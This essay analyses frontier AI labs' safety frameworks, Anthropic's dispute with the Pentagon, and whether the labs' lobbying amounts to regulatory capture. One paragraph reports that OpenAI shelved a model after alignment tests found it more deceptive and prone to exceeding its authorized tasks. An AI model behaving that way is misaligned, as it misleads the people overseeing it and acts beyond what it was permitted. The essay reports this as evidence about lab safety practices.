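At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which describe the catastrophic risks a company's models might pose and how the company will control them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published early versions in 2023. Most frameworks use if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. The Seoul signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

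*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low grades. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest on governance, at 20 percent versus 75 percent. Companies could copy internal audits and similar arrangements from other industries without a scientific breakthrough, but seven of the twelve scored zero on audits.

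Stelling and her colleagues graded what companies had written, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. Their results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 83 percent in the earlier White House study, which was much easier to do well on. Companies earned credit in that study for publishing evidence that they did fairly general things, such as advancing safety research, whereas Stelling and her colleagues graded whether a company had said precisely what it would do and who would check.

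The strategic interpretation relies on the pledges' vague wording. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", which lets them claim credit for a commitment while avoiding most of the burden. But people who don't know what next year's models will be able to do would also write vaguely, and Stelling and her colleagues accept that some of the vagueness may be pragmatic.

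### When a pledge becomes law

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls voluntary commitments the governance mechanism that actually operates for the most capable AI, and says they have the weakest design of the six arrangements compared. That description needs some qualification now that governments have begun to write laws that build on these commitments. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it.

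The labs wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. These became a template for California's law, which makes publishing a framework compulsory but leaves much of its content to the companies. Whether this amounts to regulatory capture depends on how well the law serves the public. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can fine them for breaking their own promises.

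Companies revise their frameworks often, and Stelling and her colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for example, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

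Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument about safety, but a company that didn't want to lose business to a competitor would also make it. Whatever the motive, a lab that pauses alone gives up business while the danger from other labs remains. But the revisions make the pledges less reliable for anyone deciding whether to campaign for a law, because a promise that depends on competitors' behavior may lapse when competition is fiercest.

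### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The same month, Anthropic kept a different kind of promise despite serious consequences. The Defense Department had used its Claude models since 2024 and now wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Months of negotiations failed to produce an agreement.

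On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). He then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that the government normally reserves this power for foreign adversaries, and that the decision put a $200 million contract at risk.

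Anthropic sued, and the outcomes for the two designations have differed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic while calling it a threat. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's argument that heavily restricted models might fail during military operations. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive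 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the surviving designation keeps Anthropic out of military contracts.

Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation before a planned stock market listing. It has an incentive to give a high figure while it is suing, but the loss is clearly substantial.

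### What a costly act reveals

A costly act is evidence of commitment because a company that cared only about its image would be less likely to do it than a committed one. Suppose an observer thinks there's an even chance that Anthropic is committed to its two limits rather than using them for publicity. If a committed company would refuse the Pentagon 80 percent of the time and an image-conscious one 20 percent, a refusal should raise the observer's confidence in Anthropic's commitment from 50 to 80 percent. But if an image-conscious company would refuse 60 percent of the time, the refusal should raise it only to about 57 percent.

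The strength of the evidence depends on how much an image-conscious company could expect to gain from refusing. Anthropic might reasonably have hoped that its refusal would attract customers and researchers who distrust military AI, and it may not have expected such a severe punishment. But it has kept its limits even after seeing the consequences, which is harder to explain as publicity. The refusal is especially hard to explain as an attempt to forestall regulation, because it provoked the government into acting against the company.

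The evidence also applies only to those two limits. In the same month that it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training, so the refusal doesn't show that it would accept similar losses to keep its other pledges.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

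OpenAI's delay counts against the view that a lab's internal standards never stop a product. But it is weaker evidence of sacrifice than Anthropic's refusal, because customers don't want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions either. After the June export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI also had reason to worry about how the government might respond if a release went wrong. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

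### Can a useful pledge be sincere?

A pledge that benefits a company may still be sincere. The condition p(L − s) ≤ C does not include the company's motive, so a lab that adopts strong safeguards because its staff fear a catastrophe deters campaigners just as well as one that adopts the same safeguards to avoid a law.

The motives should lead to different behavior when circumstances change. A lab that only wants to forestall regulation would promise just enough to keep campaigners from mobilizing, and would cut back when a law became less likely. A lab that cares about the risks would keep its safeguards, at least if competition didn't force it to drop them. Some frameworks did weaken after Trump turned federal policy toward light regulation, which fits the strategic explanation. But competition between the labs was intensifying over the same period, and that could have led even labs that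 care about the risks to weaken their frameworks. The 2026 midterms may provide a better test. If the defeat of industry-backed candidates makes strict laws more likely, purely strategic labs should now offer stronger pledges, even if their view of the risks hasn't changed.

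## Rules the labs favor and the charge of regulatory capture

Critics of the labs' political activity often call it regulatory capture. Regulatory capture is a much narrower concept than nonmarket strategy and is much harder to prove.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its classic form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). As quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he held that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Politicians supply regulation in exchange for votes and money from companies. Companies want it because the state can do things they can't, such as keep new competitors out. They usually outbid consumers because each company has a lot at stake, while each consumer loses only a little.

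In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define regulation as captured when the regulated industry deliberately and repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. This includes what they call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the good that regulation does.

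Anyone alleging capture in this sense has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry caused the move. Nonmarket strategy describes only a firm's conduct. It isn't capture if a lab lobbies hard and gets nothing, or if it gets a law that also serves the public, as Calgene arguably did with its tomato. Capture also doesn't have to involve corruption. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that it often grows out of routine contact between regulators and companies, especially in technical fields where risks are hard to measure.

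### Two opposite charges

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. He was alleging capture in Stigler's sense. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* had made a similar argument earlier that year, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

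Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a good reply to the fear that rules would ruin the industry, but not to the charge of capture, because an industry protected from new competitors may also thrive.

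The AI Now Institute and other critics make the opposite charge, that the labs weaken or block rules. In April 2023, AI Now and more than 50 experts urged the European Union not to exempt general-purpose models from its AI Act. Two months later, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had privately told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The final Act doesn't treat general-purpose models as automatically high-risk, but it gives their developers separate duties. OpenAI got part of what it wanted, though other companies and some governments wanted it too.

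The accusers have interests of their own, though this doesn't make their accusations false. Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, which invests in the startups he was defending. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture because of such interests.

Anthropic published Amodei's reply to Sacks a week later. In it, Amodei said that startups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) also notes Amodei's stated wish to spare smaller companies.

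### Who pays for a safety law

Sacks's charge depends on the labs gaining from rules that raise their rivals' costs, which could happen under some conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety law costs every covered company $10 million a year, whatever its size.

| Company's annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% of revenue | 0 |
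| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the exemption, the smallest company bears 100 times the burden of the largest, relative to revenue. The largest company gains from the law if it earns more than $10 million in extra profit from customers it wins from weakened rivals. With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing, and companies just above the exemption threshold bear the heaviest relative burden.

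SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which costs at least tens of millions of dollars. Of these, only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates, must publish a safety framework. The smaller ones must still publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents, so Amodei slightly overstated the exemption. But a typical startup that builds products on someone else's model has no duties under the law.

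That makes SB 53 a poor tool for shutting out small companies. It could still favor one large lab over another, because a company spends very little to comply with a law that requires what it already does. But any such advantage was probably small, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google and Meta had published theirs before SB 53 passed.

Stricter rules could have larger effects. A company that lets anyone download its model can't recall the copies, so it would have more trouble meeting a duty to withdraw dangerous models than Anthropic, which runs its models on servers it controls. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) mentions social media users who suspect Anthropic of seeking this advantage over open-source competitors.

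### OpenAI's change of position on licensing

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. Licensing is a textbook barrier to entry, as critics immediately pointed out. Altman also said that new rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source developers.

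OpenAI later took quite different positions. In 2025, it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, and Altman told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI faced more competition by then than in 2023, so if it had wanted licensing to keep rivals out, it should have pressed harder for it.

The second charge fits this record better, since OpenAI was most enthusiastic about regulation when no particular bill was close to passing. But a company that sincerely favored licensing in 2023 might have given up on it once a president who wanted light regulation took office. OpenAI's support in 2026 for state safety laws, including one with mandatory audits, also doesn't fit a simple story of opposition.

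### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and face lawsuits from the state's attorney general. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should handle such risks and that the bill would slow innovation. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators adopted several of them, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he wasn't certain.

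SB 53 replaced most of these duties with disclosure requirements. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill, and that safety and liability provisions were among those removed.

This is probably the best case for capture in American AI law so far, because companies objected to strong duties and the law that passed had weaker ones. Strong capture is implausible, because it's hard to see how Californians would be better off if the labs disclosed nothing. Weak capture is possible, but only if the stronger rules would have served the public better.

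In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that testing rules might not have worked in 2024, because nobody yet knew which tests would matter. He says that when Anthropic set rigid safety requirements for itself, 95 percent of its compliance effort could go to requirements that turned out to matter little. Legislators need this kind of information, but the claim is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't check the figure.

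After the veto, Newsom also sought advice from a group of academics and policy experts, whose June 2025 report emphasized transparency too. This weakens the case for capture, though one of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since agreed to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A job offered a year or more after the report is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced it. Even so, the pool of AI policy experts is small enough that independent advisers often go on to work for the labs.

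### Amodei's proposals and the leaked bill

In his June essay, Amodei said transparency alone was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

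In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. The bill was weaker than the essay on the points where strict rules would burden Anthropic most.

| | Anthropic's position in June | Draft bill leaked in October |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Government authorizes and inspects them against set standards | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
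| Blocking a model | Government may block models with unacceptable risks, with protections against political abuse | Commerce must convince a federal court of an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| State safety laws | Congress should override them only with a "rigorous" federal law | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

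The June position on state laws comes from The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). The terms of the draft come from Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

Hashim compares Anthropic's draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July that sets standards for evaluators, but credits the draft with better provisions on companies' security and automated AI research. The draft would require the court to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the text contained no instruction to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

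The labs could also pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper co-written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, warned that private regulators selling services to AI companies might help those companies cheat.

Anthropic's explanations of its draft bill changed. When the draft leaked, a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described it as discussion language that congressional offices had wanted. In his full reply, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand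 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Cimino defended court review as a guard against abuse, said the damage thresholds came from California law, and promised to revise the language on state laws. In December, according to EconoTimes, Amodei said he hadn't read the text and his team had gone beyond its task.

The draft fits Sacks's theory poorly because it would mainly have protected large labs from the government, whereas a company trying to shut out rivals would want tough standards that only it could meet. It looks more like an attempt at corrosive capture. But the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and a company with that experience could sincerely want a judge involved. Mowshowitz grants that officials might abuse the power to block models, but argues that a court should hear the case after the model is withdrawn, because some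 AI accidents can't be undone.

The draft hasn't become law. Terry (2026) reported on December 1, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside his company. An unsuccessful proposal can show what a company wants, but capture requires a change in policy.

### Do safety research and talk of extinction deflect oversight?

Some critics think the labs influence policy mainly by shaping what people worry about. If legislators focus on the risk that AI could end humanity, they have less time for discrimination, copyright and working conditions, where the labs face claims today. Yew and Judge (2025) extend this argument to safety technology in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, arguing that tests for dangerous abilities and methods for controlling a model's behavior can steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. SB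 53 partly fits this description, since each company writes the framework it must follow.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the best evidence against the first part of the argument. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reading about AI's existential risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This may not hold in a legislature, where time is limited and work on one risk could still displace work on another. But scientists with no stake in the labs also fear catastrophe, and that fear has produced many of the rules that now bind the labs, so promoting it would be a strange way to avoid regulation.

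A regulator can't require a company to pass a safety test that doesn't exist, so the FAA-style system in Amodei's essay would be impossible without the kinds of tests that Yew and Judge distrust. The disagreement is therefore about who sets the passing standard and who chooses the examiners. The government would set the standards under the essay's proposal, while the leaked draft left the examiners to certify themselves, so Yew and Judge's worry applies much more to the draft.

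### What studies of AI capture have found

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers gave them a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which ones mattered in AI.

Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers take up, was the most common answer, given in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Most of the experts worried about weak regulation or none, rather than strict rules that protect incumbents. Most also thought that American AI policy did not yet reflect capture.

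The interviews are dated, since they took place before the fight over SB 1047 ended and before the labs' lobbying budgets grew so large. The sample was also small and chosen partly for convenience. The interviews also show how hard it is to establish the public-interest part of a capture claim. Asked what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven.

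The AI Accountability Lab's 2026 study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, analyzed 100 news articles about four events and identified 27 patterns of industry influence. News coverage gives a more detailed picture of tactics than interviews can, but journalists are more likely to write about a dramatic lobbying fight than a quiet or failed one. A count of patterns also doesn't measure how often each tactic works.

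Neither study shows that policy changed because of the labs. Wei and colleagues collected opinions about influence, and the AI Accountability Lab collected reports of it. To show an effect, researchers would need to compare what companies requested with what governments did, and estimate what governments would have done anyway.

### Telling capture from expertise or conviction

Baron's theory is weak here because it can explain any position a lab takes, so it doesn't help us predict which one the lab will take. If Anthropic supports a safety law, an analyst can say that the company is raising its rivals' costs, and if OpenAI opposes the same law, that it is keeping its own costs down. If either company changes its mind, the analyst can call that adapting to a new political environment.

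Analysts can test the theory by working out each company's costs before looking at its position. A self-interested lab should support rules that burden its rivals more than itself and oppose rules that do the reverse. Anthropic's support for limits on chip sales to China doesn't separate self-interest from conviction, because those limits hurt its Chinese competitors. Its stance in Massachusetts may be more useful. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a disagreement over a proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. All three companies would have to pay, so researchers could check whether differences in cost explain the split. If they don't, conviction becomes a better explanation.

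Successive versions of a rule are better evidence of capture than motives are. Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared about 30 proposed and final federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments. They found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. Researchers could study SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act in a similar way by matching each amendment to the companies that asked for it. An amendment would suggest capture if only the labs wanted it and independent experts opposed it. If independent experts also supported it after seeing the data, it would look more like the labs had contributed useful expertise.

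That last condition is hard to meet while the labs hold most of the data. A lab that wanted to be believed could let outsiders examine the evidence behind its advice, including evidence for rules it dislikes. It could also publish the legislative text it gives to lawmakers, so that people could compare it with the company's essays without waiting for a leak.
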